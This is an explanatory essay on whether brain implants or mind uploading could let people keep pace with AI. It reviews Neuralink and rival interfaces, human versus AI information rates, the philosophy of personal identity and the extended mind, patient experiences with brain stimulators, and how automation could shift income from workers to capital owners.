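A decoder, which interprets brain activity, can make mistakes and still be useful, because it combines signals from many neurons and the user corrects the result. A device that sends information into the brain has to create the right pattern of activity. This is difficult because current from an electrode activates many neighbouring neurons at once, whereas they normally fire at different times. For anything more abstract than a touch or a flash of light, nobody knows which pattern to create, and it probably differs from person to person.

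Crude signals can still help. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that doctors already use electrical stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and that artificial touch has improved people's control of a robotic arm. Going further is hard, as attempts to restore vision show. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reported that after decades of work on retinal implants, every recipient was still legally blind, and the main companies had closed, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A newer retinal implant has let many people with macular degeneration read letters again, so that verdict now looks too harsh. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, was awaiting regulatory approval in January 2026, and Musk expected its resolution to be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches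 21 Global Trial Participants*.

Labelled training data are also harder to collect. Researchers can record hours of spontaneous activity from a blind person's visual cortex, but they have to ask the person each time they want to know what a particular pattern looks like to them. In *Masked Autoencoders Learn Perception-Relevant Representations from Resting State Neural Data*, Kovalev, Lozano and colleagues (2026) describe this shortage of labelled examples as a bottleneck. They try to get round it by training first on 14.6 hours of spontaneous recordings from one blind participant.

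Skills may be impossible to copy directly from one brain to another. In Jiang's example of piano playing, a pattern of activity from a pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors, all of which develop together during practice. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, which would matter more for keeping up with AI.

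More electrodes would give finer control, but every thread that carries them displaces some brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible way round this, which has been patented but is not yet a treatment. Surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain, and a device would send signals to them with light.

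### What implants have done for patients

More than 30 people had received Neuralink's implant by late November 2026, up from 21 in January. The American regulator, the FDA, has allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has not approved the implant itself. Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or for how long.

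In the weeks after the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had his surgery, some of the threads pulled out of his brain and he could no longer control the cursor as quickly, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were still working, though better software made up for much of the loss. Neuralink changed its methods in response, and reports a better signal in 18 of the 20 people who received the implant after him. In the second recipient, 39 per cent of the electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

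The company also said in January that the device had caused no serious adverse events. That is encouraging, but with only 21 people, the true rate could still be as high as 13 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). A paralysed person might reasonably accept that uncertainty to use a computer again, but a healthy person would need a much better reason.

Cursor control has improved a great deal. In a 2017 study, three people with earlier implants managed between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, a measure that combines speed with accuracy. Neuralink's *Updates* lists a record of 11.32 bits per second, set in October 2026, and puts the average for able-bodied people using a mouse at 8 to 10. The comparison with 2017 is rough because laboratories use different tasks, and Neuralink reported the new record itself.

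People can also type with the implant by imagining finger movements, with a letter for each of ten fingers, and have reached 40 words per minute. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that one participant in Neuralink's speech trial was faster, reaching 75 words per minute in the first week with 5.8 per cent errors, but notes that this is an early result from a single person.

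Academic teams have published more detailed results. A speech implant that Zheng and Meister cite reached 62 words per minute in 2023, but got about one word in four wrong when using a large vocabulary. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS could hold conversations at about 32 words per minute with more than 97 per cent of the words correct. Neuralink's participant was faster than either but less accurate than the man in California. All these systems are still much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 150 words per minute.

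Brain signals can also be decoded without surgery. Meta trained a system to do this using about 22,000 sentences that nine volunteers typed, each spending ten hours in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The system could eventually help people who can't have an operation, but the scanner is far too large to wear, and the volunteers were already typing the sentences it decoded.

### The plans for healthy users

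Neuralink hopes to start implanting its device in healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. On 30 October 2026 Musk promised that the device's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes the promise but warns readers to distinguish the company's prototypes from its clinical results. Based on the clinical results so far, the speech implant would have to at least double its speed to match ordinary speech.

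Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting anything into brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to carry information in and out with ultrasound. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that OpenAI will help it build AI models for the research, and sees such interfaces as a more natural way for people to use AI. Merge Labs wants its product to be safe and accessible for anyone, but is thinking "in decades rather than years".

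Another company, Aleph, describes how ultrasound can reveal brain activity through blood flow. Active neurons draw in more blood, and sound waves that scatter off the red blood cells show where it is going. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas ultrasound could in principle record a million separate points throughout it. In June the company published a detailed image of blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull, but it has not yet shown that the method can read thoughts. Blood flow also takes a few seconds to respond to neurons, so the recordings would lag behind brain activity.

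Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, plans to have users inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would control them to read from neurons and stimulate them. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company has raised $27 million, has so far experimented on mice, and showed guests a cap that didn't work. It hopes to start with medical uses and sell to consumers later. Kurzweil says he wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because a separate device slows people's access to AI.

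### How the speeds compare

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. English text contains only about one bit per character, because a reader can often guess the next letter. An expert typist produces 120 words, or about 600 characters, per minute, and so

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

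The same rule works for implants and for AI. AI models vary a lot in speed, but 100 tokens per second is a reasonable round number for a single copy of a current model. A token is about four characters of English, so that is roughly 400 bits per second. The last row of the table uses Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day.

| Source of the words | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
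|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's fastest reported speech result | 75 words per minute | 6 |
| Expert typist | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Clear narration | 160 words per minute | 13 |
| One copy of an AI model | 100 tokens per second | 400 |
| All of OpenAI's computers | 10 trillion tokens per day | 460 million |

One AI model writes about 40 times as fast as the typist and more than 60 times as fast as the person with the implant. Even an implant that closed this gap would let its user keep up with only one of more than a million copies of the model.

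The table omits Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second because it measures how quickly and accurately a user can select random targets on a grid, not how quickly they can write. The score rises with the number of possible targets and falls with each mistake. On a grid of 900 squares, for example, one correct choice counts for nearly 10 bits, so the record would mean a little more than one correct choice per second, which is excellent cursor control.

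The figure of 10 bits per second is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 18 for text, 35 for speech and 52 for cognition. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes an estimate of 39 for speech. Much of the disagreement is about how predictable language is, since predictable words carry less information. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a response from the implant maker Paradromics, Angle puts the limit below 50 for a wide range of tasks. At 50, a person would still be eight times slower than one copy of the AI.

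Bits also don't measure how much a choice matters. A president who answers yes or no to a proposed treaty provides one bit, while an AI may write thousands of words and still reach a wrong answer. So the table doesn't show that the faster party is in charge, but it does show that a person could follow only a small part of an AI's work word by word. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so a single copy of an AI can write about ten times as fast as a person can read.

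### Whether thought itself is the limit

Zheng and Meister think a faster link would disappoint Musk because the brain is as slow as the fingers. They predict that he would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could just use a telephone instead.

Their best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube first and then works from memory, so the two stages can be timed separately. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which works out at about 12 bits per second at a stage when the hands had little to do. Studying took nearly half the total time, but it should have been much quicker than solving if slow hands were the main problem. In another contest, a champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second.

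The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the bottleneck must come later. Zheng and Meister point out that the eye processes a whole scene at once, but people can follow only one conversation at a party. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that far more is going on in one's head than one can express. The feeling arises because people could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, which makes them feel able to think them all.

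Jiang adds a possible explanation, which is that the brain evolved to match the body's speed. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in size, but their electrical rhythms are much the same, perhaps because every brain has to control muscles that work at similar speeds. If so, bypassing the body won't necessarily make the brain faster. Jiang also distinguishes what a device can record from what a person can choose and confirm. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant in pre-clinical tests. That figure measures the device's capacity, but the objection is about how much information a person has available to send.

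Musk's complaint that people's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day supports the objection more than his case. Someone who types at 10 bits per second would reach that average by typing for 2.4 hours a day. Most people fall short because they are asleep, listening or thinking about what to say, and a faster connection would not change that.

The objection is strong but not conclusive, because every measurement of human speed so far comes from people who had to act, speak or remember something for a test. Jiang accepts that there could be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that is never expressed, and calls its size an empirical question. The cursor record of 11.32 bits per second offers no sign of one yet, since it is within the range of 10 to 12 that Zheng and Meister give for the best performance with ordinary movements in the laboratory. If implant users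 reached 30 or 40 bits per second on the same kind of task, the objection would look much weaker.

### Work that a person never has to express

Even if deliberate choices are slow, advocates of a link can reply that much of what the brain does never becomes a deliberate choice. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves, which can share work without putting it into words. A good enough link might let a person and an AI share work in the same way. The AI could use a doctor's unease about a scan before the doctor could explain it, which is the kind of unspoken knowledge Ball had in mind.

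This is possible in principle. Jiang lists attention, tiredness, emotion, error detection and half-prepared actions among the things a better implant might read. In 2017 researchers used scalp electrodes to detect the signal a person's brain produces on noticing a mistake, and a robot used that signal to correct its own sorting while the person only had to watch. But the signal showed only that the person had noticed a mistake, which is far less than sharing thoughts.

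Neuralink's newest prototypes have not gone much further. One lets a person who cannot speak think the words "Hey Neuralink" and describe a task, after which Musk's AI model Grok takes over the computer and does it. This is very useful to someone who is paralysed, but a healthy person can get the same help with a microphone. A cursor that jumps straight to its target is closer to the idea, because the software works out where the user wants to go without following every movement, though the user still chooses the target.

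The harder problem is deciding which signals count as the person's own. The brain can activate a word and then settle on a better one, and a person may prepare an action and then decide against it. If the AI asks for confirmation each time, the person's slow choices limit the pace again. If it doesn't ask, it may act on an impulse the person would have rejected. It would also collect reactions the person never meant to share, which is one reason some American states now protect neural data by law. As a compromise, the AI could use the signals freely and the person could approve only the finished result, as people already do with predictive text. That works for a sentence, but for a long plan the person would again have to judge work they might not understand.

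Researchers could test the reply with doctors reading medical scans for which the correct diagnosis is already known. The same doctors and the same AI would work under several conditions, with equal time for each:

- the AI alone;
- the AI with a doctor who speaks and clicks as usual;
- the AI with a doctor who also has a link that passes on unexpressed signals;
- the same arrangement, but with signals secretly taken from a different session;
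- the AI with a doctor whose eye movements and pulse it can follow without an implant.

The reply would pass if the working link clearly beat all the other conditions. If the AI was using the doctor's brain activity, the advantage should disappear when the signals were swapped. Comparing the link with the eye tracker would show whether the advantage required surgery. Researchers could also estimate how much information the unexpressed signals added to the AI's decisions. If a doctor made deliberate choices at 10 bits per second and the link reliably contributed another 50 bits per second, Zheng and Meister could be wrong about what a link could do even if they were right about deliberate thought.

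Neuralink's current participants might not be suitable, because most of their electrodes are in areas that control movement. Some people with epilepsy have electrodes in other parts of the brain for a week or two while doctors look for the source of their seizures, and they often volunteer for experiments. Researchers could therefore run an early version of the test without implanting anything in a healthy person.

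However, one successful test would not show that a link could let people keep pace with AI, because its advantage might disappear with the next model, leaving it useful for only a year or so. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people tended to add less as the AI got better. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, using tasks that were still difficult for it, to see whether the link's advantage lasted.

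## Whether a person who merges with a machine would survive as the same person

People who recommend merging with machines as a way to survive assume that the person who begins the process will still exist at the end. This is uncontroversial for an implant that moves a cursor. But matching the machines in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain, as Chalmers expects, and it isn't obvious that the person would survive that. He asks separately whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

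### How someone might upload a mind

Destructive uploading would start with a frozen brain. Technicians would slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the results into a computer model of how neurons behave. The slicing would destroy the brain before the model started running.

Gradual uploading could happen while the person was awake. A tiny device would attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, and other devices would do the same until no neurons were left. The replacements could sit inside the skull or run on a computer that exchanged radio signals with the rest of the brain.

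Nondestructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it alive. It would need a scanner that could record activity at individual connections between neurons, and Chalmers saw no prospect of such technology soon. He also considered reconstruction, in which a superintelligence rebuilds a dead person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony.

Uploading a mind may be a long way off. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers offered a deliberately cautious guess that researchers might need until the end of this century to simulate brain cells and their connections very well, another century to capture whatever else matters inside neurons, and a third to simulate the body and its surroundings. Superintelligent AI could shorten that, but then it would have arrived before anyone could upload themselves to keep up with it.

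### Whether an upload would be conscious

Biological theorists think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, and his main argument uses gradual replacement:

1. Suppose that a device can do exactly what a neuron does, giving the same output for every input.
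2. Tiny robots replace a person's neurons with such devices, one at a time. Because every part responds as before, the person behaves as before and reports no change.
3. By the end, consciousness has vanished suddenly, faded away or stayed throughout.
4. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron made the difference between full experience and none. The robots could also have replaced that neuron bit by bit, and then an even smaller fragment would have made the difference. This is very hard to believe.
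5. If it faded, there was a stage at which the person saw only in black and white, say, but went on describing colours correctly and believing that nothing had changed. A conscious being would have been completely out of touch with its own experience, which is also hard to believe.
6. So consciousness most likely stayed throughout, and a full upload would be conscious too.

Chalmers says the first step is an assumption. If neurons do something that no computer can simulate, they have no exact equivalents and the argument fails at that step. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt and so aren't fixed components. Chalmers answered that a good simulation would adapt in the same way, and that small errors would not matter if they were no larger than the brain's ordinary noise. His answer seems right in principle, though it may require simulating a great deal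 of chemistry.

Biological theorists can also dispute the fifth step by pointing out that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people who lose their sight after a stroke, for example, insist that they can still see. But those patients walk into furniture and make up excuses, while the person in the thought experiment makes no mistakes about anything else. The argument makes fading seem very strange but doesn't show that it is impossible.

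Chalmers adds that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so consciousness in silicon is no more puzzling than consciousness in a brain. But each of us knows from our own case that a brain can be conscious, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a chip. Asking an upload wouldn't help, because an exact functional copy would say the same things whether or not it was conscious. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, hardly anyone will doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right, but for the same reason, people would come to believe this whether or not it was true.

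### Copies and originals

Even if uploads are conscious, an exact duplicate of a person, with the same thoughts and feelings, would be somebody else, because killing the original would still do harm if the duplicate lived on. Two beings with the same organisation are therefore not necessarily the same person.

Chalmers imagines that a scanner uploads a man called Dave without harming him. BioDave gets up from the scanner, and DigiDave wakes in a computer. BioDave seems to be Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If the scanner destroys the brain instead, DigiDave is no different. If he was only a copy before, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn him into Dave. This suggests that destructive uploading kills the person uploaded.

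Another argument suggests that the person would survive. Suppose that doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with exact equivalents, for 100 months. He is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems any different. Anyone who thinks he dies must say either which month's replacement (or which neuron's) kills him or that he dies gradually. If he is conscious throughout, his stream of experience also continues unbroken from the old brain to the new one, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to think he survives. The doctors could then carry out the same gradual replacement in hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he would not survive an instant replacement, which is a form of destructive uploading.

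These arguments can't both be sound. Which one fails depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

| What identity follows | The upload destroys the brain | The upload leaves the brain alive | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living brain or body | Dave dies | BioDave is Dave | Dave dies at some point |
| Psychological continuity, such as memory and character | Dave survives | Both have a claim to be Dave | Dave survives |
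| Psychological continuity, but only for the closest successor | Dave survives | BioDave is Dave | Dave survives |

Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey included a question about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, but none about uploading. Thirty-eight per cent leaned towards calling teleportation survival, and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

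Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of this debate, thought that what matters in survival is a psychological relation to a later person, not identity. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with much of his memory and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two different people. But if either half alone would have given him everything he wanted from survival, it would be odd to call the operation a disaster because both halves worked. He can stand in the relation that matters to both people at once. Chalmers thinks this is the best answer an optimist can give about BioDave and DigiDave, the original man and his uploaded copy.

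If the technicians offered to kill BioDave painlessly because his upload, DigiDave, was running well, BioDave would take little comfort in that. Parfit's defenders can reply that BioDave has had new experiences since the scan, or that his fear rests on a mistaken belief in some deeper fact about who he is. Chalmers is tempted by the second reply. He suspects that if there is no deeper fact, people have no special reason to care about their own future, though he finds it impossible to stop caring about his. Uploading would then be as good as ordinary survival, but only because ordinary survival is worth less than people think. Someone who accepted this would have little reason to upload out of fear of death.

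### Schneider's objection

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that merging with a machine may end the life of the person who chose it, without anyone noticing. Her book *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, criticizes a view she calls patternism, which holds that a person is the pattern of processing in their brain, whatever it runs on. Kurzweil has compared himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water is always changing.

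Schneider borrows her main example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. After the scan, he finds himself still in the machine and still ill. The android takes over his legal identity, and he goes to live out his days on the moon. Both have Jake's pattern, but only one of them can be Jake, so having the pattern can't be enough. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Only the man who was scanned meets that condition, so if she is right, the company's customers are replaced by their androids rather than transferred into them.

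Chalmers, answering a paper by Schneider and Joseph Corabi, points out that some objects jump from place to place. A university can move to another town by decree, and a database can move between computers. These examples show there is no general law against such jumps, but they give little reason to think Jake would survive one. Whether a university is still the same one is partly a matter of convention, and Chalmers himself thinks personal survival depends on more than convention.

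A patternist could say instead that the android is Jake only if no better candidate exists. But Jake's survival would then depend on what happened to somebody else. The android would be Jake if the man in the scanner died just before it woke up, but someone else if the man recovered.

The better reply is that gradual replacement meets both of Schneider's conditions, at least if the new parts stay inside the skull. The pattern persists, and the person follows an unbroken path, with no finished copy appearing somewhere else. Schneider writes that her extra condition would rule out any kind of uploading, but her example supports this only for uploading by scanning and copying.

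Her warning about enhancement is harder to answer. After too many changes, she writes, whoever remains may not be you, even if the new parts are conscious. An exact replacement preserves Dave because it doesn't change how he thinks, so it doesn't make him any cleverer either. People who merge to keep up with AI want their thinking to change. Chalmers believes they could survive even a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. Growing up is a bit like that, since a woman of sixty shares few thoughts with the girl she was at six. But Kurzweil hopes for a millionfold expansion. The human memories might then be a tiny part of the resulting mind, and it is unclear how much the original person would gain from its existence.

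Chalmers is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind and says he would choose it over staying in an ever slower biological body. He leans towards thinking he would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. Competition with AI would push people towards whichever method was ready first, and he reports a common view that destructive uploading may be ready first.

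### Minds that already include tools

A partial merger leaves the brain in place and adds to it. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that people have long been doing this. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape, people would readily call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

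Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there, just as a woman called Inga remembers it and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. It counts as part of his mind because

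- he nearly always consults it when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he trusts what he finds without checking;
- he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last condition is necessary. They also conclude that Otto himself extends beyond his skin, so interfering with his notebook might be as serious as interfering with his body.

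The philosopher Brie Gertler replies that only occurrent states, the thoughts and experiences a person is having now, strictly belong to the self. This excludes the notebook, but also Inga's memory whenever she isn't using it. Clark and Chalmers had already objected that such a self would contain too little to explain how people stay the same over time.

Clark has since returned to the thesis in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), a paper about language models. Under the 1998 conditions, an AI that stores and retrieves a user's own notes has a good claim to be part of the user's mind. An AI that gives advice has a weaker claim, because it composes answers the user has never seen or accepted. A sensible user also checks those answers, so the AI fails the third condition. An AI therefore becomes more a part of a person's mind as they stop questioning it, which isn't always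 good for that person. Clark's own worry, according to New Scientist, is that people who extend their minds into generative AI make themselves vulnerable if the service becomes unavailable.

None of this threatens survival the way destructive uploading does. If Otto lost his notebook, he would be worse off, but he would survive.

### Who makes a decision that a device helped to form

Otto's notebook only returns what he put into it, whereas an AI can suggest what to want. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins a term for cases in which generative AI helps form a person's intentions, such as in drawing or writing. A writer who accepts a program's next sentence may never know what they would have written. But they can reject the sentence, and for a text, that is probably enough to make them the author.

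A device's suggestion is harder to reject if the device also affects the brain that evaluates it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who had a brain stimulator. While it was on, he was permanently manic, and medication could not control the mania. His doctors thought he could not give informed consent in that state. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt authentic with the stimulator on and alienated with it off, but this is speculation based on her reading of the case, not on anything he said.

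One sensible rule would be to ask people before the operation what changes they would accept, and to ask again with the device off. That works for a stimulator with a switch, but it wouldn't work if someone's thinking depended on the device, because they couldn't consider the question properly with it off.

*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* warns that AI could run some future implants with no control by the user, although on many accounts such a device would be part of the person. People also have impulses they don't control, but no company can rewrite those with a software update. If a person's implant acted on such an update, it would be hard to call the act theirs merely because the implant was inside them.

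### What patients with brain implants report

The nearest thing to evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric disorders. It shows how people's characters and sense of control can change. These changes can't settle whether someone survives as the same person, because a patient who says he is a different person since the operation still owes the money he borrowed before it.

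The largest of these studies, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), is reassuring. Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked people with Parkinson's disease before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. Six months after surgery, 23 of the 49 who completed the study showed clearly more of at least one of these characteristics, and four showed clearly less. Their partners and other carers gave similar ratings.

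Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, got more negative answers. Twelve of 17 patients with stimulators said they had become less outgoing, and 14 of their relatives thought they had become less emotionally stable. But the participants were looking back, typically over about four years, during which the disease had also progressed. Merner and colleagues took ratings before and after surgery, so their result is better evidence about the first year, though it doesn't rule out slower changes.

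People with psychiatric disorders often want to change. For *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017), researchers interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had been treated with deep brain stimulation. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. These numbers are a poor guide to how common each experience is, because the researchers chose participants for variety. The interviews also show how hard it is to say who the real person is. One man, called Adrian in the paper, had been ill since he was 13. He became much more open within minutes of the stimulator being turned on, and he later switched from listening to the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He thinks he is now the man he would have been without the illness. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but she says he is not the man she married.

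Neither Adrian nor his wife is an ideal judge of the change. She never knew him without the disorder, and he is judging with the brain that changed. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease whose relatives found them more impulsive after surgery, though the patients themselves reported no increase. An enhanced person's assurance that they were still the same would be weak evidence, because they too would be judging with a changed brain.

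These stimulators don't make anyone cleverer, and most of them contain no AI. A closer comparison is an implant that learned to predict epileptic seizures from brain activity and warned the user through a handheld device. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people who received it. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one of them said that the device "became me". A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth, who had coped until then by pretending that she didn't have epilepsy, felt that she had no control because of the constant alarms, and she became depressed. The implant changed how some of these people saw themselves, even though it never stimulated the brain.

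Few other studies have asked patients such questions. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 works from the past ten years. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, reviews and similar works, ten were interview studies, and only two contained original quantitative data.

Removing a device can also do harm. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) draws on interviews over six years with one woman from a trial of a seizure-predicting implant. She felt more capable of acting while she had the implant and reported lasting trauma after doctors removed it. If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the doctors may have removed part of her.

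## Who would gain and who would lose

People who live through a singularity, or who merge with machines and remain themselves, could still end up much richer or poorer than their neighbours. In a singularity, that would depend mostly on who owned the machines. With merging, it would depend on who could get the enhancements and how they affected everyone else.

### How income could move from workers to owners

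Labour's share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest, capital's share, goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and everything else used in production. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why more machinery has usually meant higher wages. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As hammers multiply, each one earns its owner less, while hands become relatively scarcer and more valuable. If robots needed no workers, adding more of them would no longer raise wages in this way. Robots could multiply without becoming less useful, and their owners would collect a growing share of national income.

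Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen once AI could do every kind of work that growth depends on. In simplified form, output would be

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, A is the output of each unit of computing power, and H is the computing power that AI would need to do the work people do. Total wages are A × H. People still earn wages because their work frees computers for other uses. But the size of the population limits H, while Q can keep growing.

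Suppose that A is 1, H is 60 and Q is 40. Output is 100, and workers receive 60 of it. If computing power grows to 940, output rises to 1,000. Workers still receive 60, but labour's share has fallen from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, while the owners' income has risen from 40 to 940. A 10 per cent levy on output would now raise 100, which is more than total wages. Even if the levy discouraged so much investment that output reached only 600, it would still raise as much as people earned from work. A tiny labour share therefore doesn't have to mean poverty, but without a levy of this kind, people who owned nothing would get none of the extra 900.

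### What would make wages rise or fall

In Restrepo's model, no employer pays a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same job. If AI needs $30 worth of computing power to do an hour of a translator's work, the translator can't charge more than $30 an hour. If better software halves the computing power needed, the limit falls to $15. Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed for a job eventually stops falling, and concludes that wages would on average end up higher than before such AI existed.

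*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) treats Restrepo's conclusion as much less certain. Restrepo compares no automation with complete automation, but today's workers start from an economy that is already partly automated. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and colleagues also point out that AI could remain too expensive to replace people in many jobs for decades, which would protect wages but delay the growth from automation.

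In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects wages to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. As long as people do a step that nothing else can do, faster machines make that step more valuable. Once machines can do the last such step, the supply of workers no longer limits production.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives figures for three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030, but does not assign them probabilities. In the paper, "cognitive" jobs are management, professional, sales and office jobs.

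| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
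| Labour's share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario resembles the example above on a smaller scale, with total labour income almost unchanged and nearly all the gain going to owners. Office workers lose, while electricians and builders gain because their skills become relatively scarce. This split depends on the model's assumption that robots don't progress rapidly. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between AI and research, so it can't produce a singularity.

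Wages depend heavily on how easily companies can add machines and data centres. If these are hard to expand, the owners of existing ones can charge more, and the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 per cent below its path without AI instead of 9.7 per cent above it. If companies can add as many as they like without raising the cost of capital, the average wage ends up 30 per cent above that path.

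How easily cognitive workers could be compensated also depends on the size of the gain. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 per cent of national output would fully compensate them, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 per cent ahead. But Korinek and colleagues describe another case, in which AI spreads widely but is only moderately more productive than the people it replaces. Output rises by 7.2 per cent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain. In a later interview with Patel, Trammell called such an outcome possible but thought the window for it was narrow, because AI that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow very fast.

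### Whether the gap would keep growing

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily.

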